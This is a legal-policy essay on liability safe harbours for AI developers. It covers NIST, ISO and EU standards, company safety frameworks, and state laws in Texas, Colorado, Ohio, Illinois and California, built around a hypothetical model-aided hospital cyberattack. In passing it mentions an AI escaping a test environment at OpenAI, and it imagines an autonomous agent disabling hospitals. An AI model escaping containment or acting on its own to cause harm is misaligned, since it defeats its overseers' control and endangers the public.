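NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the standard that American legislators mention most. NIST published it in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind, and divided it into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", for example, an organisation should determine and document how much risk it will tolerate, which a developer could do by documenting a high tolerance. NIST also recommends stopping development if catastrophic risks are present, "until risks can be sufficiently managed", but a court would have no measure of what is sufficient.

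In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Berkeley researchers Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) supplement NIST's framework, which they call "generic voluntary guidance," with more definite steps for developers of large models. At a minimum, they expect developers to identify foreseeable misuse, including cyberattacks, have testers attack the model to look for dangerous capabilities, and consider the results before deciding whether to release it. Using this version, a court could at least establish whether the developer had tested its model's hacking ability, but it would still have to decide how much testing was enough.

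The Generative AI Profile, NIST's July 2024 supplement to its risk framework, covers 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions. Developers can choose the actions that suit them. If a statute rewards "substantial" compliance with the profile, neither side in a lawsuit would have a clear way to know how many actions are enough.

Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is easier to check. The standard sets requirements for a company's AI management system, such as assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. Independent certifiers assess companies against it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. A court could confirm that the certificate existed and covered the right part of the business. But the certifier assesses how the company is run, not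 whether any particular model is safe, so the certificate wouldn't resolve the hospital's complaint about the model.

In a paper discussed by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, Jim Dempsey, who teaches law at Berkeley, proposes that liability for ordinary software should depend on the product, and a safe harbour on the process used to develop it. This is sensible where experts know which product flaws are inexcusable, such as a password shared by every customer's device. There is no agreed list of inexcusable flaws for frontier models, so a safe harbour based on process would lack a firm minimum standard for the model itself.

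The Ohio Legislature has considered a bill that would require operators of AI systems that control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy conforming to NIST's framework or an international standard, such as ISO's. A vague standard does less damage as a duty than as a safe harbour. If a company follows a vague duty badly, the public gains little, but an injured person doesn't lose a claim.

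The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must evaluate their models before release, arrange outside evaluation in many cases, and report serious incidents. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and a court could apply that kind of deadline fairly easily. But signatories still define their own risk levels and decide, with reasons, what level is acceptable. A court would again have to look to the developer's own document on that question, which is the hardest one.

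### Grading the developers' own frameworks

The company safety frameworks that SB 53 now requires could also serve as the standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them for SaferAI, a research organisation. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in aviation, nuclear power, finance and similar industries, and recorded the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

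Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Best practice across all companies | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
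| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

These percentages depend on strict criteria that measure a young industry against others that have had decades to learn from accidents. The criteria are adapted from an earlier proposal by a group that included some of the same researchers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective, that they recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that a company may do more or less than its document promises. The frameworks they scored date from before SB 53 took effect.

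The wording of the frameworks matters more to a court than their scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. All of them scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several judged risk relative to their competitors' models, which would allow precautions to weaken across the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. They add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

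They also describe a checkable commitment, in which a developer names a measurable sign of danger and a measurable safeguard, and promises to have the safeguard in place if a model shows that sign. For instance, a developer might promise that if a model can break into a realistic test network unaided, its filters will block at least 99 per cent of the hacking requests that testers try. The hospital's lawyers could ask for both test results and compare them with the promise.

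If a statute protected any developer that followed its own framework, though, a company would take a legal risk each time it made a promise like that. A developer that promised 99 per cent and achieved 97 would lose its protection, while a competitor that promised "appropriate" filters would keep it. Some companies have already weakened their commitments between versions, often without a clear explanation, and such a statute would give them another reason to do so. A legislature could avoid this by deciding for itself what frameworks must contain. The peer ceiling suggests that it could build a much stronger standard entirely from promises that at least one company has already made.

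### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter of state law containing Texas's AI act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids a fairly short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate against protected groups.

The chapter includes a rebuttable presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". A company can benefit from it without following any framework. But most of the chapter's prohibitions depend on what the company intended, and none depends on how careful it was, so the presumption has very little effect. It is probably left over from an earlier, stricter draft that imposed a duty of care.

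Under another clause, a defendant can't be held liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The company must find the violation as well as follow the framework. A company that finds it through its own testing gets the same protection without following any framework, so following NIST's adds little protection in practice. The clause doesn't require the company to fix what it found, although a separate rule blocks a lawsuit if the company cures the violation within 60 days of a notice from the attorney general.

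All this affects penalties and court orders that the state seeks. The penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 for a violation, and up to $40,000 a day if it continues. The chapter gives injured people no right to sue, and its defences apply only to the attorney general's actions, so they would not defeat the hospital's negligence claim. Texas would also have trouble penalising the developer for the attack, because a defendant isn't liable when another person uses its system in a forbidden way. The attorney general also can't collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, which might exclude an escape from a test environment like the one at OpenAI. No court is known to have ruled on these provisions in their first year.

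### Colorado

Colorado enacted a stronger reward for compliance but repealed it before it took effect. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Companies using these systems would have needed risk management programmes aligned with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, as LawFuel notes. A company that followed such a framework, and found and fixed a violation in specified ways, would have had an affirmative defence against action by the attorney general.

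Legislators postponed the act to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May, before any court could test the defence. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the general duty of care with specific requirements. Developers must tell the businesses that use their tools about intended uses and known limitations. Those businesses must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and must offer human review of unfavourable decisions where commercially reasonable. Instead of the affirmative defence, companies get 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them (Byte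 Back, 2026). The attorney general can withhold this cure period for knowing or repeated violations.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that removing the defence matters less than it appears to, because clearer duties reduce the need for one. A company can check whether it sent a notice, but it can't be nearly as sure that a jury will think it took reasonable care. This is evidence that a legislature can make companies' duties clear without also protecting them from lawsuits.

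Colorado's legislators wrote twice that compliance is not a defence to breaking any other law, and they preserved existing remedies, including product liability. They limited developers' liability in one respect. In a discrimination suit, a developer can be held liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. This limit applies whether or not the developer followed any standard.

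The example has limits, because notices and human review are much easier to specify than the safety of a frontier model. The act also covers only decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care, so it wouldn't affect the hospital's claim over a cyberattack.

### Ohio's cybersecurity defence

Ohio has gone further than Texas or Colorado, though its law covers data breaches rather than AI. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, in force since November 2018, gives a business an affirmative defence if it maintains and complies with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The list includes several NIST documents and the ISO 27000 series on information security. When a framework is revised, the business has a year to conform to the new version. The standard for an adequate programme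 depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools.

The defence covers tort claims alleging that poor security led to a breach of personal information. In the hospital's case, if the intruder also stole patient records in Ohio, the patients might sue the hospital, which could use the defence if it had followed the federal security rules for health data. The AI developer couldn't use it against the hospital, because the hospital's complaint is about what the model did for the intruder. The defence also wouldn't protect the hospital against the dead patient's family, since a delayed transfer is not a data breach.

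Plaintiffs can often avoid the defence. Mondaq's *Ohio Law Offers Safe Harbor to Companies Meeting Cyber Standards* (2019) notes that it doesn't cover breach of contract, and that when victims are in several states, their lawyers can choose a court outside Ohio. An AI developer with customers everywhere would face the same problem with any single state's safe harbour, which helps explain why OpenAI asked for federal protection.

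Other states have copied Ohio or tried different rewards. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) sorts their laws by legal effect, and Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) compares the laws' conditions. Together they cover most of the range of rewards, from a limit on damages to near immunity.

| State | What the business must do | What it gains | What defeats the protection |
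|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Follow a listed framework or a reasonable programme of its own | Defence to state-law claims over security failures | Knowing of a threat and not acting on it |
| Iowa | Follow a listed framework and spend at least its maximum probable loss on security | Defence to tort claims | Spending too little |
| Connecticut | Follow a listed framework | No punitive damages | Gross negligence or wilful conduct |
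| Texas | Follow a recognised framework and have fewer than 250 employees | No exemplary (punitive) damages | Lacking a suitable programme |
| Nevada | Meet the payment card standard, or encrypt data if it takes no cards | No damages for a breach | Gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
| Tennessee | Nothing specific | No liability in class actions | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

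Utah's exception would be valuable in an AI law. Under it, the developer would lose its protection, however good its paperwork, if it had seen the intruder's account asking for hacking help a week earlier and done nothing. Tennessee's law is the weakest model because it protects businesses without requiring anything in return. In Iowa, a company that expects a breach to cost up to $5 million must spend at least that much on security, and Quinn Emanuel thinks this requirement will make the law much less useful in practice. A frontier developer could find a similar condition impossible to meet because its worst case might be a catastrophe.

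It is still unclear how well Ohio's version works in court. After eight years, there is no well-known case in which a company won by proving it had followed a framework. Some disputes may have settled quietly because of the defence, and others may have gone to courts outside Ohio.

Ohio also had better frameworks to draw on than a legislature writing a similar law for AI would. Security engineers have debated cybersecurity frameworks for many years, and some list many specific controls. A court would find it much harder to determine whether an AI developer had "managed" the risk that its model would help a criminal than whether a company had encrypted its patient records.

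### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act contains a presumption of conformity, which differs from the rebuttable presumption in the hospital's case despite the similar name. European standards bodies write technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's official journal, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the act's requirements covered by it, so the company has less to prove to its regulator.

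A developer can rely on the code of practice for general-purpose AI to demonstrate compliance until a suitable European standard exists, but only the standard creates a formal presumption of compliance. Stelling and colleagues also describe the code as a means of demonstrating compliance to the EU's AI Office. The standards have been slow to arrive, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the EU AI Act's implementation.

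The presumption of conformity doesn't decide claims for damages. If the hospital in Lyon sued, a French court could treat the developer's adherence to the code as evidence of care. The presumption might help the developer indirectly against the patient's family. The family could rely on the revised Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect only if the developer had broken mandatory safety rules, which the developer could more easily deny with a presumption of conformity. They could still argue that the model was defective even though it complied with those rules.

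No court is known to have applied the AI Act's presumption, but the EU's highest court has considered an older one for building materials. In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued its supplier after a mineral in the crushed rock beneath a Dublin youth centre caused the floors and ceilings to crack. EU law presumed that materials meeting the relevant European standard were fit for use. The Court of Justice held that this presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding, under general sales law, whether the rock was of merchantable quality. The case concerned a contract and a different EU law, so it doesn't settle how courts will treat AI. But it suggests that a developer that has satisfied the AI Office may still have to defend its model in a national court.

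## What happened to the bills that offered AI developers a liability shield?

Two American bills would have barred some lawsuits against AI developers that published documents about their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in Congress in June 2025. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 in Illinois in February 2026. Neither became law. The RISE Act stalled quietly. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly opposed each other over the Illinois bill until OpenAI disowned the bill's main provision.

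### The RISE Act

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, defined a developer as anyone who built or modified an AI product, or sold one under their own name, regardless of size. But it protected developers only from claims that arose when a "learned professional" used the product to serve a client. A learned professional was someone with a licence, a duty of care to clients and independent judgement, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer.

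If a doctor asked an AI system to check a prescription and it missed a dangerous interaction with another drug, the injured patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice, but not a developer that had met the bill's conditions. A doctor who paid the patient probably couldn't recover any of that money from the developer either, because the immunity wasn't limited to claims by clients. The hospital in the cyberattack would have kept its claim against the developer, because the intruder was not a professional serving a client.

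Lummis argued that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. The bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", she said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025). That is fair because the client deals with a licensed professional, often insured, who has a good chance of catching the model's mistakes.

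Some patients would still have had nobody to sue successfully. The bill's definition of an error included false or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", so the immunity extended to mistakes that a careful developer might have prevented. A doctor who checked the answer as thoroughly as the profession expects and still missed the problem wouldn't have been negligent. The developer would have been immune, so the patient would have borne the whole loss.

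In return, developers had to publish a model card before release, a technical document on the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. They also had to publish the model's specification, including its hidden instructions, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to the people who rated its answers. They could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and had to give a written reason for each redaction. They also had to warn professionals clearly about known failures.

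No agency would have checked any of this in advance. A court would have had to decide whether a model card was at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", a test that is easy to pass if the whole industry discloses little.

A developer lost its immunity if it acted recklessly or with wilful misconduct, and the bill did not cover claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The developer also had to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), the shield would disappear if a developer missed that deadline. The bill's text was more lenient, because a late developer lost protection only if the missing update caused harm after the deadline. If a developer learned on 1 March that its product had missed a drug interaction, it had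 until 31 March to update its documents. A patient injured on 20 March couldn't have used the delay against the developer unless it had been reckless in not disclosing the problem sooner.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed the bill. Its policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought that 30 days could be too long in a crisis and that companies might redact too much. He also noted that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret. Any law that offers protection in exchange for disclosure has this weakness, because a company with something alarming to hide may turn the offer down.

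The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still there in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025). The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the introduction. The bill's intended start date, 1 December 2025, passed without a vote. Unless Congress acts on it within weeks, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

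### What SB 3444 would have protected

The Illinois bill, SB 3444, or the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, dealt with much larger harms. It covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. Such a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

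A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, lists the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but under the bill's text, a chemical weapon that injured 30 people would not have counted.

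The hospital's claim would have survived because the attack killed one person and a human was directing it. If an AI agent acting on its own had instead disabled hospitals across Illinois and 120 patients had died, the shield could have applied, even though no human intruder would have shared the blame. If it had, the families could have sought compensation only from whoever started the agent, provided they could find that person and that person could pay.

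The exception for recklessness would have helped few victims. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that never thought of an obvious test would be careless but not reckless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*) that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it carries on a highly dangerous activity. That standard is close to strict liability, whereas SB 3444 would have shielded developers even from claims of ordinary negligence. The bill also didn't specify who had to prove or disprove recklessness. If that burden fell on the victims, they would have needed evidence of what people inside the company knew.

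### Ninety victims or 120

Suppose a terrorist uses a model to help make a chemical weapon and releases it in a Chicago railway station. The developer had published its documents but had negligently, though not recklessly, failed to run a test that would have revealed the danger. Assume each seriously injured person could win $2 million in an ordinary negligence suit.

| People seriously injured | Developer owes under ordinary law | Developer owes under SB 3444 |
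|---|---|---|
| 90 | $180 million | $180 million |
| 99 | $198 million | $198 million |
| 100 | $200 million | Nothing |
| 120 | $240 million | Nothing |

Under this bill, the developer would have been better off if its mistake had injured 120 people than if it had injured 90. With 120 victims, all of them would have lost their claims, including the first 99. A cap on damages would at least have left the victims something to divide.

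The lawsuits would have been strange because the developer's lawyers would have tried to show that more people were seriously injured, while a victim with damaged lungs would have had to argue that strangers' injuries were minor. The bill didn't define "serious". Someone who sued early might have lost the claim months later, when a hundredth person fell ill. SB 53 counts only deaths and injuries from a single incident, but SB 3444 had no such limit, so a developer could have tried to reach 100 by adding together the victims of separate attacks.

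The Illinois bill would have exempted developers from liability for disasters that met a threshold similar to the one California uses to decide which disasters a large developer must prepare for.

### Nobody had to judge the documents

The safety protocol had to contain a "high-level summary" of seven subjects, including the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and security. Some of these requirements were easy to satisfy. For example, a developer had to state "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could comply by saying it wouldn't use any. It could also redact proprietary information without giving a reason, whereas the RISE Act would have required one.

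The bill did not require an agency to review the protocol or an auditor to check that the developer followed it. After a disaster, a court could have checked that the protocol covered the seven subjects and that the developer had followed it. But the bill did not let the court reject a protocol for being weak, so a developer with a poor one would still have been protected unless it had been reckless.

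The developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release of the frontier model". The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a deployed model, but on a literal reading, a developer that stopped monitoring the day after release would have kept its shield. This could matter a great deal for the chemical attack, since noticing the terrorist's questions might have been the best chance of stopping it.

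A developer could also skip both documents if it reasonably foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. Frontier companies often describe new models as modest updates. A court could have questioned that description, but only after people had been hurt.

The Illinois bill also offered two easier routes. A developer with a similar protocol qualified automatically if it agreed to follow the EU's code of practice or let a federal agency examine its models, even if the models did poorly in the agency's tests. OpenAI had proposed the same two routes to California in 2025, but there the benefit would have been less paperwork. In Illinois it would have been a liability shield, which is worth much more to a developer.

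Another clause treated a developer as compliant if it followed another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. A company that complied with California's SB 53 might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois, even though SB 53 deliberately leaves injured people's claims alone.

### OpenAI and Anthropic take sides

Illinois senators discussed the bill at a hearing on 9 April. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes it as an initiative of OpenAI. Tolomia reports that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified in favour of the bill, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework instead. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

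Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade group, told the senators that smaller companies struggle to keep up with differing state laws and that some companies might leave Illinois if it became a "compliance outlier". The concern about smaller companies does not fit this bill well, because a company that has spent $100 million on computing for one model is not small.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, argued for regulation, saying that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. This was awkward for the bill's supporters because the shield would have covered deaths from such weapons. Wisor also cited polling that he said showed most people in Illinois support AI regulation, especially to protect minors. His group had an interest in that result because it was backing a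 rival bill, SB 3261. Support for regulation in general is also weak evidence of what people think about a liability shield, since their answers would depend heavily on how the pollster described the shield's conditions.

Anthropic came out against SB 3444 the following week. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Munis that a transparency law shouldn't be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" was an exaggeration, because the shield covered only critical harms. But the shield would have protected Anthropic too, so its opposition is better evidence of principle than its support for SB 53, which mostly required what the company already did. Still, Anthropic risked fairly little by opposing the bill, since experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass.

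Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required large frontier developers to have a safety plan good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out. Every year, an outside auditor would have assessed whether the developer had followed its plan and listed any parts too unclear to check. That list would have exposed the vague promises that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' frameworks.

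SB 3261 would also have prohibited a large developer from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The state Attorney General could have sought up to $1 million for a violation even if no one had been hurt. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to remove most of a similar power from SB 1047, so its position had changed somewhat by spring 2026.

The bill also required large chatbot companies to plan for harm to children and report it. Munis writes that developers would be liable if a model caused a child's death or severe distress, but the bill's text is more limited. It provides for fines when a company breaks the bill's rules, but it neither gives the child's family a new right to sue nor takes away any existing claim.

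### The case for the shield

The best argument for SB 3444 is that it would have given careful developers some certainty about their liability while leaving reckless ones exposed. After an attack that kills hundreds of people, a jury will know exactly which precaution would have prevented it, and may conclude that any reasonable developer would have taken it. Damages could ruin a company that had followed the best practice of its time, and developers have no settled standard they can follow beforehand to avoid this. The offer of protection might also have persuaded companies to publish safety documents, which Illinois law did not require.

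Hindsight does bias juries, and the lack of a standard is a real problem, but the bill let each developer write its own standard and then protected the developer for following it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped legislators draft stricter liability bills, described this to Munis as "near total protection" in return for "a very weak requirement".

Illinois would also have gained little from the documents in return for granting immunity and giving up its residents' claims. SB 53 had required large developers to publish very similar ones since January 2026, and anyone in Illinois can read a framework that a company posts online for California.

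The fear that liability could ruin a developer is a reason to cap damages or require insurance, but a poor reason to eliminate damages, particularly when the bill created no fund for victims. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws doesn't support a shield either, because states can adopt the same duties without changing what a developer owes the people it injures.

### OpenAI drops the shield

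In mid-May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in new written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach and a path towards national standards. Some people had taken the company's silence about the safe harbour as an endorsement.

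That explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was nearly all the bill contained. Under SB 3444, developers had to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted immunity, so without the immunity they could have ignored the bill. Cunningham had also described the bill as an OpenAI initiative, and it was consistent with OpenAI's request for federal liability protection a year earlier. The reaction to the bill was hostile, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". It seems more likely that OpenAI wanted the shield, or at least was happy to have it, and changed its mind after that reaction.

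The change was still substantive. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, apparently the first time it had backed outside audits in a state bill, according to Transformer. A spokesperson said that getting legislation right was an iterative process and promised to do everything possible to get SB 315 enacted. But Niedermeyer rejected only the safe harbour in SB 3444, which leaves room for a narrower one, as does the blueprint that OpenAI published a few weeks later.

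Anthropic also accepted less than it had wanted. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 3261, switched to SB 315 after negotiations involving both companies. She attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks, but did not say whose they were. SB 315 left out the rules on chatbots and children. A bill in the Illinois House kept them, and Anthropic supported both bills.

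SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline several times, then returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. BillTrack50 (2026), a service that follows state legislation, showed no further action in July.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that injured people can't sue under it. Victims of an attack like the one in the railway station would therefore have to rely on ordinary tort law, whether there were 90 or 120 of them.

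## Should an independent assessor's certificate count in court?

A main weakness of SB 3444 was that a developer's documents could protect it from liability without independent review. California's SB 813 was originally more careful, and would have protected a developer in court only if private experts approved by the state had examined and certified its AI system. By the time Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, legislators had removed the protection and kept the outside experts.

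### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed the underlying idea, which she calls regulatory markets. She set it out for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) with Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. A government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can meet it. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that misses the target.

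In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposed letting developers opt in to oversight by a private body that checks whether they meet "a heightened standard of care". In exchange, they would gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of scheme and now calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action* proposes a broader safe harbour for certified developers, covering all tort liability in the state.

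*Liability for Misuse of Models*, a commentary, lists several checks in Ball's scheme. The private body would audit each developer once a year. The government would periodically audit the private body and could revoke its licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's failures. A developer would lose its protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The attack on the hospital is the kind of misuse Ball had in mind. If the developer held a certificate, the hospital would lose its case unless it could prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. The hospital would benefit in return only if the certifier demanded more than ordinary care, which would make such an attack less likely.

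A reply to a reader on Hyperdimensional suggests weaker protection for harms above a certain size, where the developer would get only a rebuttable presumption. SB 3444 would have done nearly the opposite, because its protection for developers began at 100 victims.

A voluntary scheme also depends on developers being afraid of lawsuits. The Dispatch points out that if legislators made liability law less burdensome, developers would have less reason to join, so the scheme's supporters would have a reason to oppose reform. Hadfield's compulsory version avoids this problem because companies have to take part even if they get nothing in return.

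### Updating a standard quickly

The best argument for private bodies is that AI changes faster than legislation. Ball notes that legislators wrote many legal thresholds before developers began training "reasoning" models, and that these thresholds would have missed some models plainly at the frontier. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, so a statute that attaches duties to a particular model soon becomes hard to apply. Fathom adds that the technology is too complex for most government regulators to assess. A private body that learned of a new way to get hacking help from a model could add a test for it within weeks.

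SB 813's timetable supports the complaint that legislatures are slow. The bill took almost 18 months to pass after it first dealt with AI, and the state has until January 2028 to decide how it will choose IVOs. But those delays would also hold up a private scheme, since the private bodies can't start work until the government approves them.

Faster updates are also useful only if the standards get better. A private body could relax a test as quickly as it added one, probably with less public attention than a legislature would get. A government agency with the power to update technical rules could also move faster than a legislature. Ball thinks a single central regulator would work badly for practical and political reasons, and CAISI's small budget gives this some support. Still, the need for frequent updates is a reason to delegate technical decisions to experts, not a reason to let developers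 choose and pay those experts or to make courts accept their conclusions.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, as the old digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. By 26 March 2025, its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced the contents with a plan for certifying AI systems, which Fathom sponsored. The Attorney General would designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. If one of them had certified a system before it injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence to any claim except one of intentional misconduct.

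The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the protection a certificate would have given "near total immunity". A defendant could have won simply by producing a valid certificate. The protection would also have extended beyond developers. The committee's staff imagined a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered anything from the company or the developer.

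The staff thought the defence would discourage care after certification. A developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers beyond what the certifier required. A business using a certified system would have a reason not to look for dangers at all, because evidence that it knew of one might help a victim prove intent. The staff also warned of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers lowered their standards to attract clients.

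The state would have had few ways to stop such a race. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the AI industry and reported the result to the Attorney General. The Attorney General would have had to designate at least one certifier and couldn't have modified a certifier's plan. The Attorney General could have revoked a designation after a certified system caused significant harm, but that wouldn't have helped the people already injured. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers and that it was one of them, so it had an interest in the market it wanted the state to create.

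McNerney agreed to change the defence to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care. Only developers would benefit from the presumption, and the Attorney General would write rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest. The committee approved the bill 10–0. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The hospital would need such evidence in any negligence case, so the amendment removed most of the certificate's legal value.

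In January 2026 legislators rewrote the bill again, removing the presumption and adding a new state commission that would designate IVOs. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection and gives no reason for dropping it. TechNet, which had also opposed the 2025 version, complained that the new scheme "lacks clear incentives". That is a fair criticism of a voluntary scheme, since developers had less reason to pay for certification once it brought no protection in court.

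A clause on lawsuits returned in July in a much weaker form, which would let a court consider an audit without being bound by it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) presents the clause as one of several responses to feedback from interested groups.

| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect of a certificate or audit | The hospital's position |
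|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence | Loses unless it proves intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Has to offer contrary evidence, which it needs anyway |
| January 2026 | None stated | Has an ordinary negligence claim |
| July 2026 and final law | Relevant evidence | Has an ordinary negligence claim, and either side can use the audit |

### The law Newsom signed

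No immunity, defence or presumption survived in the final text of SB 813, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The text provides that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that SB 813 failed, but only its liability shield failed.

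The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had asked for roughly this result in 2025. They argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims because of a poor one. Under the final law, the hospital could still tell a jury that the auditor never tested the model's hacking ability, or had found a weakness that the developer did not fix.

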